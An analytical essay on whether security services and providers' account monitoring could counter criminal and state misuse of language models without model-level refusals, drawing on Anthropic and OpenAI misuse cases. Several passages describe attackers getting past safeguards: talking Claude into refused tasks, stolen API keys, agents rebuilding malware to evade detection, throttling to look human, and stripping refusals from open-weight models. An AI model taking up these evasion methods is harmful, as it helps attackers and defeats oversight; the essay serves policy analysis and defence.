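# Could state security services detect and disrupt LLM misuse without model-level restrictions?

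## Misuse, model-level restrictions and what security services can see

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that produce text and computer code in response to written requests. Recent ones also work as agents, running programs and correcting their own mistakes to reach a goal the user sets. Most people use these models through a provider, a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells or gives access to it. Some users commit fraud, spread propaganda or break into computers with the models' help. Harm that a person or group causes with a model is usually called misuse, to distinguish it from harm that the model causes on its own.

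Providers respond partly with model-level restrictions, which are limits on what the model will do for anyone. A provider can train the model to refuse certain requests, add a filter that blocks the answers, remove dangerous knowledge, or withhold the model from release. All of these make the model less useful to honest users. In July 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, described how the filter on its Claude Fable 5 model treats questions about computer security. The filter blocks a "safety margin" of requests that Anthropic would prefer to allow. It also blocks penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems and find weaknesses, because Anthropic cannot yet reliably tell these testers from attackers. The same difficulty arises outside computer security. *AI safety is not a model property* argues that a model lacks the context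 to prevent only the bad uses. For example, it doesn't know whether the essay it is writing is somebody's homework.

A security service, by contrast, starts from a crime or a suspect and investigates particular people, without affecting everyone else who has the same software. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) point out in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that societies mostly deal with deliberate harm this way, by finding and punishing crimes rather than by taking tools away. This raises the question of whether intelligence agencies, cyber agencies and police could counter criminal and hostile use of LLMs if the models refused nothing.

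Some people would rely mainly on law enforcement. The venture-capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies and so has a financial interest in the answer, wants governments to train prosecutors and enforce existing law against people who misuse AI, and to leave model development alone. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, doubts restrictions for a different reason. Once a model with a given ability exists, the computing power needed to build a similar one falls fast, often from a world-class cluster to a laptop within a couple of years. Keeping that ability from criminals then takes increasingly intrusive controls that work less and less well. Toner wants societies to use the time before the ability spreads to harden likely targets, and does not conclude that police can handle the remaining misuse.

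Although Anderljung and Hazell emphasise law enforcement, they favour restricting some capabilities where later measures fail, where the harm is very large, or where a restriction can be designed to leave honest users mostly unaffected. They would limit what drug-discovery models produce, because arresting the perpetrator cannot undo a chemical attack. Fraudulent emails look much like marketing emails, so a filter that blocked them would also block a lot of legitimate marketing. For fraud, Anderljung and Hazell would rather log suspicious requests and investigate the users who keep making them.

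### Three places to stop misuse

LLM misuse can be stopped in the model, on the provider's platform, or by the state. Model-level restrictions work in the model. On the platform, the provider reviews what its users do, which is called account-level monitoring. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how investigators collect leads from detection tools, outside partners and public sources, identify who is behind the activity where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, and pass findings to governments when relevant. A referral is a provider's report of a named user to the police. The state does whatever needs legal force, such as intercepting messages or arresting someone.

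Account bans and police referrals target individuals for what they did and leave the model's answers to everyone else unchanged, so they are not model-level restrictions. A provider could sell a model that never refuses a request and still monitor its logs, close extortionists' accounts and report them to the police.

The same software can serve as a model-level restriction or as account-level monitoring, which makes the two easy to confuse. A classifier is a program, often a smaller AI model, that sorts requests into categories. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Anthropic uses its classifiers to decide whether to allow, monitor or block a request. A classifier is a model-level restriction when it blocks the request, and account-level monitoring when it logs the request for a human to read and the user still gets the answer. Anthropic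 runs both kinds, with fast classifiers that block in real time and more powerful ones that search afterwards for attempts to get around the first. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says it may respond to activity that looks unsafe by blocking the output, passing the request to a less capable model, or escalating the case for enforcement.

A provider's response to suspected misuse depends heavily on what records it keeps. Under OpenAI's developer page *Cybersecurity checks*, a business customer whose suspicious traffic passes a set threshold can temporarily lose access. If the customer has given each of its users an identifier, OpenAI can cut off only the user responsible, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organization may lose access. OpenAI also blocks individual requests from customers whose data it has agreed not to retain. Similarly, under Anthropic's *Real-time cyber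 safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, security professionals can apply to have some blocks lifted, but only if they let Anthropic retain their data.

Blocking and record-keeping are therefore partial substitutes, and a provider that gave up blocking would probably have to keep more records and read more of them. Users would lose privacy, and they would lose more if governments made monitoring compulsory, as some of the proposals examined in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) would do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that monitoring helps developers end service to malicious users, but warns that some misuse is hard to detect and that enforcement can get in the way of useful safety research.

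All of this assumes that a provider runs the model. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it themselves. When someone misuses one on their own computer, there is no account to ban and no company log, so the state has to detect and disrupt the misuse without a provider's help. The developer may have trained the model to refuse some requests, but users can often remove the refusals.

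### One extortion attack, and who holds the evidence

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers several crews that steal data and demand money not to leak it, including suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters collective. Following their attacks from start to finish shows where traces of an extortion collect.

An attacker who gets access to a model through an ordinary account gives the provider a payment method, sign-in addresses and every request. These affiliates instead broke into companies and stole their API keys, the credentials a company's software uses to call a model. They used one stolen key to run attacks for roughly three weeks. Anthropic still received every request, but under the name of the key's rightful owner, who could have noticed usage it had not ordered. The attacker's network operator could see when an encrypted connection ran to the provider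 and how much data passed through it, but could not read the contents.

Then the attacker looks for a way in. One French-speaking operator used ten rented machines in Amazon's cloud to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. The results went directly to a Telegram group. At this step a hosting company has the best evidence, because it knows which customer rented the machines and how they paid. This operator also carelessly exposed the address of one of the servers.

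A break-in leaves traces with both the model provider and the victim. In one theft, which reached the data of about 200 organizations through a single software company, AI agents did nearly all the work. An agent's commands pass through the provider, so the provider can in principle watch the break-in, and the victim's own logs, if it keeps any, record the same commands. But one affiliate went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, and no agency that has to write to a company for its records works that fast.

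After taking more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment-card records, the crew posted it on a public website to pressure the victim into paying. The victim has the threat in writing, and the website's host has a customer record. The model provider sometimes has a copy of the threat too. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) describes a 2025 case in which a criminal had Claude calculate ransom amounts from stolen financial data and write the notes that appeared on victims' screens. An investigator with both the provider's logs and the victim's machine could match the two.

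If an extortion victim pays, the money moves through a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange, which records the transfer. The AI provider normally doesn't see it. Anthropic writes that its visibility into a propaganda campaign "ends once it's live". When agents run an extortion, the provider can watch for longer, but it probably still can't see the payment.

If the same crew had run an open-weight model on its own computers, there would be no provider logs and no stolen key whose owner might notice its misuse. There would still be the rented machines, the victim's logs, the ransom note, the payment and possibly the attacker's own files. Lawfare reports that the research group OALABS received a copy of a hacker's working directory from a compromised computer. The directory contained a record of partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. That hacker used models from Anthropic and OpenAI,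 but someone running a model locally would also have a working directory. The state would mainly lose early warning, since most of the remaining evidence appears only after someone has been harmed.

### Which agencies can get at it

Victims often volunteer the information they have. Others who hold information may want a legal order before sharing it, and the agencies that might ask for the information have very different powers.

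| Agency | Kind | Interception | Legal demands for data | Seizure | Arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA), US | Intelligence | Foreign targets abroad | Communications companies, where a statute allows | No | No |
| GCHQ, UK | Intelligence | Yes, under warrant | Communications companies, under warrant | No | No |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), US | Cyber | No | Narrow, to identify owners of vulnerable critical systems | No | No |
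| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), UK | Cyber | None of its own; it is part of GCHQ | No | No | No |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), US | Police, with a domestic intelligence role | Yes, under court order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| National Crime Agency (NCA), UK | Police | Yes, under warrant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Intelligence services can look for attackers abroad whom the police cannot reach, but their authority to do so can lapse. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) describes Section 702, an American law, as permitting warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad with compelled help from US companies. The law expired in June 2026, and Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that by mid-July Congress was in no hurry to restore it.

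Cyber agencies mostly warn, advise and help victims recover. They learn a good deal from others: NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) draws on industry knowledge, academic work and public sources as well as classified intelligence. They cannot raid anyone, but the police can. In the extortion case, the police could demand the Amazon customer's details, seize the leak site and, if the operator lives in a country that cooperates, arrest them. An extortionist in a country that will not extradite has little to fear from the FBI beyond a public indictment and the loss of some servers.

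### Coverage, precision, recall and base rate

Any comparison of these approaches depends on four quantities: the base rate, recall, the false positive rate and precision. Suppose a provider has 10,000 accounts, and extortionists hold 10 of them. The base rate, the share of accounts held by extortionists, is 0.1%. The provider's classifier flags 8 of the 10 extortionists, so its recall, the share of real cases it flags, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of honest users it flags, is 1%, or about 100 of the 9,990. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 8 out of 108, or about 7%. Most alarms are false even though the classifier is fairly good, because honest users far outnumber extortionists.

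Coverage is the share of all misuse of a given kind that a measure can detect or stop. If 10 of 40 extortionists use one provider's LLM and the remaining 30 use other providers or open-weight models, that provider's monitoring can cover at most a quarter of the 40, even with a perfect classifier.

Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to decide whether such a measure is worth having, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. It multiplies two ratios:

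- Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- Targetedness Ratio = (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

For accounts rather than single uses, the first half of each ratio is (10 ÷ 9,990) × (80 ÷ 1), or about 0.08, which is the 8 right alarms divided by the 100 wrong ones. The rest of the ratio depends on the stakes. If stopping an extortionist saves $500,000 and wrongly closing an honest account costs $1,000, the benefit is 40 times the cost. If the criminals are petty spammers who each do $500 of damage, the measure costs 25 times what it saves.

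Blocking and logging differ in the last term, the effect on honest uses. The classifier makes the same 100 mistakes in both cases, but when an alarm only sends a file to a human reviewer, an honest user who sets it off loses little besides some privacy. The 9,890 honest users who never set it off also lose some privacy, because the provider has to keep their records to check them.

Another advantage of watching accounts rather than judging single requests is that an attack takes many requests. If a monitor has only a 2% chance of noticing each one, and the attack needs 200, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. This assumes that the chances are independent, but an attacker who finds a disguise that works will reuse it, so the real figure is probably lower. Honest users also face a greater risk of false alarms as they make more requests. If one harmless request in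 a thousand triggers a false alarm, a user who makes 200 has an 18% chance of setting off at least one.

Real figures rarely allow any of these calculations. For example, Anthropic reported banning 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Nobody outside the company knows how many of those bans were mistakes, and nobody, including Anthropic, knows how many attackers it missed or how many were using something other than its models, so the number of bans isn't enough to calculate the recall or coverage of its monitoring.

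## Provider investigations: Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report

Anthropic publishes case studies from its investigations as well as ban counts. The latest collection, which Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* dates to 10 September 2026, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: computer intrusion, covert propaganda, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers.

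The investigators picked cases that were notable or new, and Anthropic warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so they aren't a representative sample. The collection contains nine propaganda operations and one fraud operation, for example, but these counts don't show how common each is among Claude's users. Anthropic's most restricted models appear in only one case, which involved distillation.

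### From a signal to a ban

Anthropic detected seven of the nine propaganda operations through its own tools or an investigation already under way, and outsiders tipped it off about the other two. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner, pointed it to an operation in the Central African Republic, where a Russian speaker was using Claude to write a radio station's scripts and employment contracts that made loyalty to Russia a condition of the job. The project also independently confirmed who the people involved were, which would have been hard to do from chat logs alone. The other tip came from OpenAI, which had noticed a repeat offender on its own platform. Anthropic looked for similar activity in Kenya and found an account that had Claude write political tweets in batches of 50.

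Some investigations begin when a filter blocks a request. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to study changes that would make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous, and to do the work at a military institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Without a filter, the model would have helped with the application. The classifier behind the filter could have logged the request and alerted an investigator instead of blocking it, but by then the applicants would have had their draft.

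Next, the investigators read through the user's activity to work out its purpose. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had asked Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Anthropic notes that each request looked mundane. But the same user also had Claude write briefings for their director that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Someone reading all of the user's activity could see the purpose, but a filter that judges one request at a time would probably have let nearly all of it through.

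The logs can also contain information an intelligence agency would badly want. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It test-fired a rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why.

Identifying who is behind an account depends heavily on what users reveal. Users of three Iranian accounts hid their location but named their cities, institutions and job titles in conversation. In other cases the evidence is weaker. Anthropic has only low confidence that the person who used Claude to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security, and it doesn't know who ran the Kenyan account. Such evidence may be enough to justify a ban, but a prosecutor would need much more.

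The company then bans every account it can link to the operation, and there can be many. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fabricated news. Investigators also write new detection rules in case the user comes back. Finally, they share technical traces and findings about the group with whoever can act on them, which is known as threat-intelligence sharing. For example, one Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised their users as human, although Claude was playing thousands of them. Anthropic counted at least 25,000 people who talked to these personas in two weeks. It gave Apple and Google the names the studio published under, because only they could remove the apps from their stores.

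### GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation

Anthropic labels hostile groups "GTG", for "Generative Threat Group", followed by a number. It links GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies.

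It was particularly interested in military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, and spent several days taking that system apart to learn how it worked and who supplied the parts. It also broke into at least three companies that run guest WiFi for hotels to infect the devices of guests connected with Ukraine. It took over the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. Outside Europe, it stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

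Anthropic could follow all this from the attacker's side in its logs. AI agents chose and registered web addresses, sent the deceptive emails, and watched for recipients who fell for them. Other agents checked whether security products had started to detect the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. The human operator intervened mostly to improve the agents' instructions.

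This automatic rebuilding weakens one of the main uses of threat-intelligence sharing. A company that learns what a piece of malware looks like can search its network for it, but only until the attacker changes the malware. Anthropic argues that each new detection used to force attackers into slow, expensive work, and that AI has reversed this. The ban should therefore have hurt the group more than sharing a list of its malware would have, because it took away the agents that did the rebuilding. This advantage lasts only until the group sets up the same agents on another model.

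Lists of victims probably stay useful for longer. Anthropic identified some organizations from the group's planning and reconnaissance, and a government could in principle warn these before anyone broke in. It could also tell those that had already lost data what the attackers took.

The ban could not recover the email the group had already copied from at least eight organizations, including a national prosecutor's office. The group had also registered its own devices inside some victims' systems, and these would keep working until each victim found and removed them. Anthropic doesn't say when the operation began or when it was detected, so outsiders can't tell whether it ran for days or months before then.

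Microsoft, whose software runs on many of the machines that spies attack, published its own account of the hotel WiFi technique in July 2026. It had found traces of that part of the campaign without seeing any of the group's conversations with Claude. Microsoft could still have done this if GTG-20006 had run an open-weight model, but the planning, the target lists and the agents' instructions would have stayed hidden.

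### Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for Mali

Anthropic also banned a user, probably an independent consultant in Mali's capital, who had used Claude to do most of the engineering on a platform called Lakana 360. The customer was Mali's state intelligence service. The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls from all three of the country's mobile networks, which together have about 25 million SIM cards. It can recognise a speaker's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and guess when people are meeting in secret.

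Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, but at the consultant's request, the component that writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number does not require one. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented detentions and abductions of opposition figures and journalists by Malian security services, so the people in these dossiers have good reason to be afraid.

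Claude helped design and build Lakana 360 but does not run it. The intelligence service operates the software on its own premises with its own models, and Anthropic acknowledges that banning the consultant does not affect the finished product. To stop the project, monitoring had to detect it while the consultant was still writing code.

Threat-intelligence sharing is also little help here, because the national authority that would normally act on a tip is the customer. Foreign governments could publicise the system or impose sanctions, but they can't switch it off. The Mali case is typical, since state-aligned organizations, including Chinese police units and Iranian security agencies, ran nearly all the surveillance operations in the collection. It makes little sense to ask whether security services could replace model-level restrictions for this kind of misuse, because they are the ones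 misusing the model.

Model-level restrictions did not reliably stop the Iranian units either. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic concedes that many requests to build surveillance software got through. Such software looks a lot like other database and web software.

Other operations also kept something after Anthropic closed their accounts:

| Operation | What the accounts had been doing | What the ban left in place |
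|---|---|---|
| Weapons group in Yemen | Writing guidance software for rockets and missiles | A simulation toolkit that runs offline, without Claude |
| Air-defence targeting software, China | Building and revising the software through 12 versions | The software, connected to a model on the developer's own network |
| Fabricated news, Bangladesh | Writing headlines and stories in batches | Videos already scheduled for publication on YouTube |
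| Platform for virology researchers | Giving scientists in unserved countries access to Claude | The operator, who regained access within days |

### GTG-1002, the espionage case of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives a clearer timeline for an earlier case, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, used Claude to attack about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. In a typical intrusion, it spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, then a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack.

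Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, described the detection to Congress in December 2025. According to the record, House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the detection came within two weeks of the group's first confirmed attack. An automated system raised the alarm, and a human investigation began at once. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them over the next ten days, so the group may have kept some access for more than three weeks after its first attack.

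Two weeks is a long time, since one intrusion takes an afternoon. Representative Seth Magaziner asked why it took so long, and Graham answered that the group had invested heavily in hiding its activity. Graham also testified that investigators had used the group's working hours to help identify it. The operators worked Chinese business hours, with lunch breaks, and took Chinese national holidays off.

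The group's speed also made it easier to notice. At its peak, it sent thousands of requests, several every second, far faster than any person could type. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because it was sustained. An attacker could slow down to look more human, but would lose much of the benefit of automation.

Only a handful of the roughly 30 attempted intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's bans may have prevented more, but Claude's mistakes also hindered the operators. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had given other teams its access to some victims' systems. Bans on Claude accounts would not affect that access.

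The group had already persuaded Claude to comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse when account-level monitoring detected the activity. This supports the view that monitoring could detect and disrupt much misuse on its own, although it is unclear from this case how many less skilled attackers gave up when Claude refused them.

Graham also told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the Chinese group used an American model because it was the best available, which let an American company see the group's activity. He was arguing for limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic supports. But the same reasoning counts against refusals, because a user whom Claude refuses may switch to a model that nobody monitors.

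Anthropic notified the affected organizations, the authorities, and other AI companies with which it had agreements to share threat information. It published its findings in November, about two months after detecting the campaign. In September 2026 it wrote that the operating model documented in this case had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

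### What Google sees

Google runs the Gemini models, but its security staff also study break-ins at other organizations, so it can find AI misuse without the attacker's chat logs. *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026), given to a House subcommittee in June 2026, describes criminals who used an AI model to find and exploit a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. They planned to use it against many victims at once, but Google told the maker, which fixed the flaw before the mass attack could begin.

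Joyce, who heads Google's threat-intelligence group, did not name the AI model, but the fix protects users who install it whether the criminals wrote the exploit with a commercial model, an open-weight model or no model at all. Neither the police nor the AI provider has to identify anyone. However, somebody has to find the flaw or the exploit in time. This was the only confirmed case Google had seen by then of criminals or spies developing a zero-day exploit with AI, but Joyce expected that others were already in use.

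Some of Google's other findings came from watching how people use AI. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known exploits, and a group with suspected links to China used AI agents to probe technology firms in Asia. Joyce also said that attackers don't need the newest models, because they get good results from weaker ones by building software around them that automates the work. If so, withholding only the most capable models would not stop much of this activity.

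### Channels for sharing

Most of the large Western providers are American, so American law largely determines what they can safely share. A company that hands over information about its users, or compares notes with a competitor, risks being sued. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lowers this risk by giving privacy and liability protection to companies that share data about cyber threats. (The law has the same initials as the cyber agency CISA, and people often call it CISA 2015.)

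The Act's future has been uncertain. When the House Committee on Homeland Security held a hearing in December 2025, the Act was due to expire on 30 January 2026. Shri Thanedar, a Democratic congressman, wanted a ten-year extension so that companies could rely on it. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, and Michael Coates, who invests in security companies, also supported renewal. If the Act lapses, a provider can still send its findings to the government, but its lawyers have more reason to object.

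Even when the Act is in force, it covers only some of what providers find. Its protection applies to data about cyber threats, such as GTG-20006. A company that wants to report a propaganda radio station or a worrying virology grant would probably need another legal basis.

Companies also share information directly with each other. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All have signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry and computer security. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, testified alongside Joyce in June 2026. He asked for clearer guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export-control law, and on when information they volunteer to an agency might become public.

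The main disagreement is over whether AI needs its own institution. Companies in industries such as energy and health care share warnings about attacks through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers. In written answers to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham asked Congress to set up formal channels between AI companies and the government, modelled on those that already serve critical infrastructure. Meserole opposed building entirely new channels, arguing that strengthening trusted relationships is faster. The Forum runs one of the existing channels, so it has an interest in that answer.

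Which of them is right depends on what is limiting sharing. If companies hesitate because of antitrust law, a new centre wouldn't help unless Congress also changed the law. If the problem is that too few organizations take part, a centre could help a lot. Chinese developers and smaller American ones are outside the Forum, as are the hospitals and local governments that attackers target. A centre could bring in at least some of them, but it would still depend on companies choosing to report.

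### What governments did with the information

Providers describe what they sent to governments in much more detail than anyone describes what governments did with it. At the December 2025 hearing, Dale Strong, a Republican congressman, asked what visibility the Department of Homeland Security and CISA have into the misuse of AI tools. Graham did not know. Another member asked which part of the department deserved thanks for working with Anthropic, and Graham offered to follow up. Graham tests models rather than investigating users, so these answers are only weak evidence that the department wasn't involved.

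The House Committee on Homeland Security seems to have learned about GTG-1002 largely from public accounts. In a letter of 26 November 2025 to Anthropic's chief executive, the committee (2025) cited the company's report and the press, and wrote that Anthropic had "reportedly" mapped the operation and coordinated with authorities. The hearing that followed is the clearest official response on record.

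The September 2026 collection mentions no arrest or prosecution resulting from Anthropic's information. In one case, an Iranian user compiled handbooks for targeting American warships. Anthropic banned the account and told the authorities but doesn't report how they responded. Intelligence agencies rarely announce that they have warned a target or moved a ship, so their silence is not a sign that they did nothing.

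Many of the users were also out of reach in countries such as Russia and Iran. Others were in countries that do cooperate, including a French advertising agency that Anthropic links to about 70 fake news sites. But publishing slanted stories under invented names may not be a crime. A security service that receives a provider's findings can therefore be unable to reach the user or have no law to charge them under, and the provider's ban may be the only penalty.

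### The misuse that nobody found

Like the count of 832 banned accounts, these case studies cover only misuse that a provider noticed. A longer list next year could mean more attackers or better detection.

Some of the published cases show that detection can be slow or fail. Anthropic's own tools had apparently not flagged the accounts reported in the two tips about propaganda. Anthropic says it disrupted the French agency's network "early", meaning before it attracted a real audience, but by then the network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The network probably operated for at least eleven weeks, because its sites were already running in September 2025 and the collection covers only activity that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards.

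A provider also sees only the part of an operation that uses its own models. The dating-app studio used other companies' models to write suggested replies and edit photographs, and the virology platform used a competitor's model. Both appeared in Anthropic's logs because they also used Claude, but an operation that used only other companies' models would not have appeared there.

A method biologists use to count fish in a lake can also estimate how much a detector misses. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks. Suppose a provider's own tools find 70 propaganda operations in a year. Researchers and other companies, working separately, identify 20 on the same platform, and 14 of these are among the provider's 70. The tools' recall is then about 14 ÷ 20, or 70%, and the total number of operations is about 70 × 20 ÷ 14, or 100.

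The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, but careless operators are easier for everyone to spot, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. The true number of operations would probably be above 100, but even a minimum estimate would improve on what anyone has now.

Anthropic has not published the figures needed for this calculation. It identifies the two tips that led to new propaganda cases but does not say how many other tips concerned accounts it had already banned. The members of the Frontier Model Forum could compare lists without publishing any names, but the comparison would still miss anyone who uses only open-weight models.

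## Reporting users to police: the Tumbler Ridge account

A provider can also notice a dangerous user and tell nobody outside the company. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. About eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence but had not contacted the police. Her case is a better test of how account-level monitoring and ordinary policing work together than those of the many banned hostile groups whose host governments won't arrest them, because police could have visited her within days.

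### The flag, the ban and the second account

OpenAI gave its version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that an automated system flagged the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers then read it. The reviewers closed the account for breaking OpenAI's rules. They did not refer the user to the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required for a referral at the time.

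*OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* (The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal) reports that about a dozen employees discussed a user who had written about gun violence over several days. Some wanted to call the police, but management decided against a referral. British Columbia is now suing OpenAI and alleges, in a claim no court has tested, that the review team recommended a referral and the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

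The software flagged the right account, and people read it months before anyone was hurt, so detection worked at this stage. The failure came in deciding whether to tell police, and the requirement that a threat be "imminent" probably had a lot to do with it. It is unclear whether the user was already planning an attack in June 2025, but if she was, it was eight months away. An imminence test suits an emergency call, where officers have to reach someone within hours. Waiting for that kind of urgency wastes time that police could use, in this case eight months, to talk to the family, arrange treatment or ask a court about the guns in the house.

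The ban achieved little because the user opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who come back, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the second account only after the user's name became public. OpenAI then gave that account to the police. In late September, Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that the company had still not told a journalist whether its systems ever flagged the second account. Either reviewers missed or dismissed a second warning, or the classifiers failed to flag a person whose first account they had caught.

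In a December court filing, OpenAI said ChatGPT had also refused more than 1,800 of her requests and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays TechCrunch. This count comes from a defendant and leaves out the requests that ChatGPT answered. Still, it suggests that the logs held a lot of evidence. A classifier could have counted the 1,800 requests even if ChatGPT had answered them, so detection did not depend on the refusals. A person with access to guns can also carry out a shooting without a chatbot's help, which limits what refusals can prevent. For this kind of violence, a provider's records are probably more useful to the police than its refusals.

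The police already knew of her without a referral from OpenAI. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab, a law professor in British Columbia, notes that officers had made several mental-health calls to her home, that she had been involuntarily hospitalized more than once, and that police had seized guns from the household, which the guns' lawful owner then petitioned to get back. Diab concludes that the professionals closest to her already knew a great deal about the risk, while OpenAI had only her chats.

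I think the same facts also support a referral.

Police had the medical history and knew about the guns, while OpenAI had months of recent conversation about violence, but nobody had both. British Columbia claims in its filing that one call to the federal police, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), could have prevented the attack. That depends on what officers would have done with another report about someone they had already visited, which no trial can settle with certainty.

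### A looser test for referrals

O'Leary's letter also described a change to the referral rule. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will contact the police, and mental-health and behavioural experts now help to judge difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 under the new criteria. Almost any warning looks clearer after a shooting, and OpenAI refused to give British Columbia the conversations that would test this claim. However, a journalist at Mother Jones reviewed large parts of both accounts, Vennavally-Rao reports, and a federal judge later refused to seal the logs in full, allowing only narrow redactions, according to Bot Mutiny.

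According to the letter, OpenAI worked on the new criteria "several months ago", which seems to be before the attack. If so, it loosened its test while it had a case on file that met the new one, and nobody reopened that case. Diab reports that the company did not agree to review past cases until early March, after Solomon met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A lower threshold affects people whom reviewers have already cleared only if someone reviews their cases again.

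OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) explains the procedure in more detail. Automated tools search what users write and how they behave. Trained staff read whatever the tools flag, together with the surrounding conversation, and either dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation that scores the risk against set criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The standard still requires the risk to be both imminent and credible after the change, but the amount of evidence a reviewer needs to reach that judgment is different.

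Some staff thought OpenAI was still too reluctant to report users to police. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them* summarises a second Wall Street Journal investigation, which AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) dates to 2 May. In a meeting, employees had pushed for more than the 15 to 30 referrals OpenAI typically made in a year, and the legal team had argued for users' privacy.

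### What 200 referrals can show

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, compared with the four to eight it would have made at the old rate. If both figures count the same kind of referral, referrals rose at least 25-fold. ChatGPT's audience grew far more slowly, so most of the rise probably comes from the looser test for referrals, better detection or both.

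OpenAI still referred only about one in 6 million users during the quarter, based on the 1.2 billion weekly users it reported in September. That ratio alone can't show whether 200 referrals is too many or too few, because nobody knows how many users were planning violence.

An invented example shows why the reviewers' threshold matters. Suppose 1,000 of the 1.2 billion users are planning an attack, and a classifier flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. That produces 900 correct alarms and about 1.2 million false ones. At five minutes a file, reviewing them takes about 100,000 hours, or a week's work for 2,500 people. Suppose the reviewers then recognise 90% of the real cases and clear 999 in 1,000 of the false alarms. OpenAI refers 810 dangerous people and 1,200 harmless ones to the police. If the reviewers worry more about missing an attacker and clear only 99 in 100 false alarms,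 OpenAI refers 12,000 harmless people, and most of the police's work is wasted.

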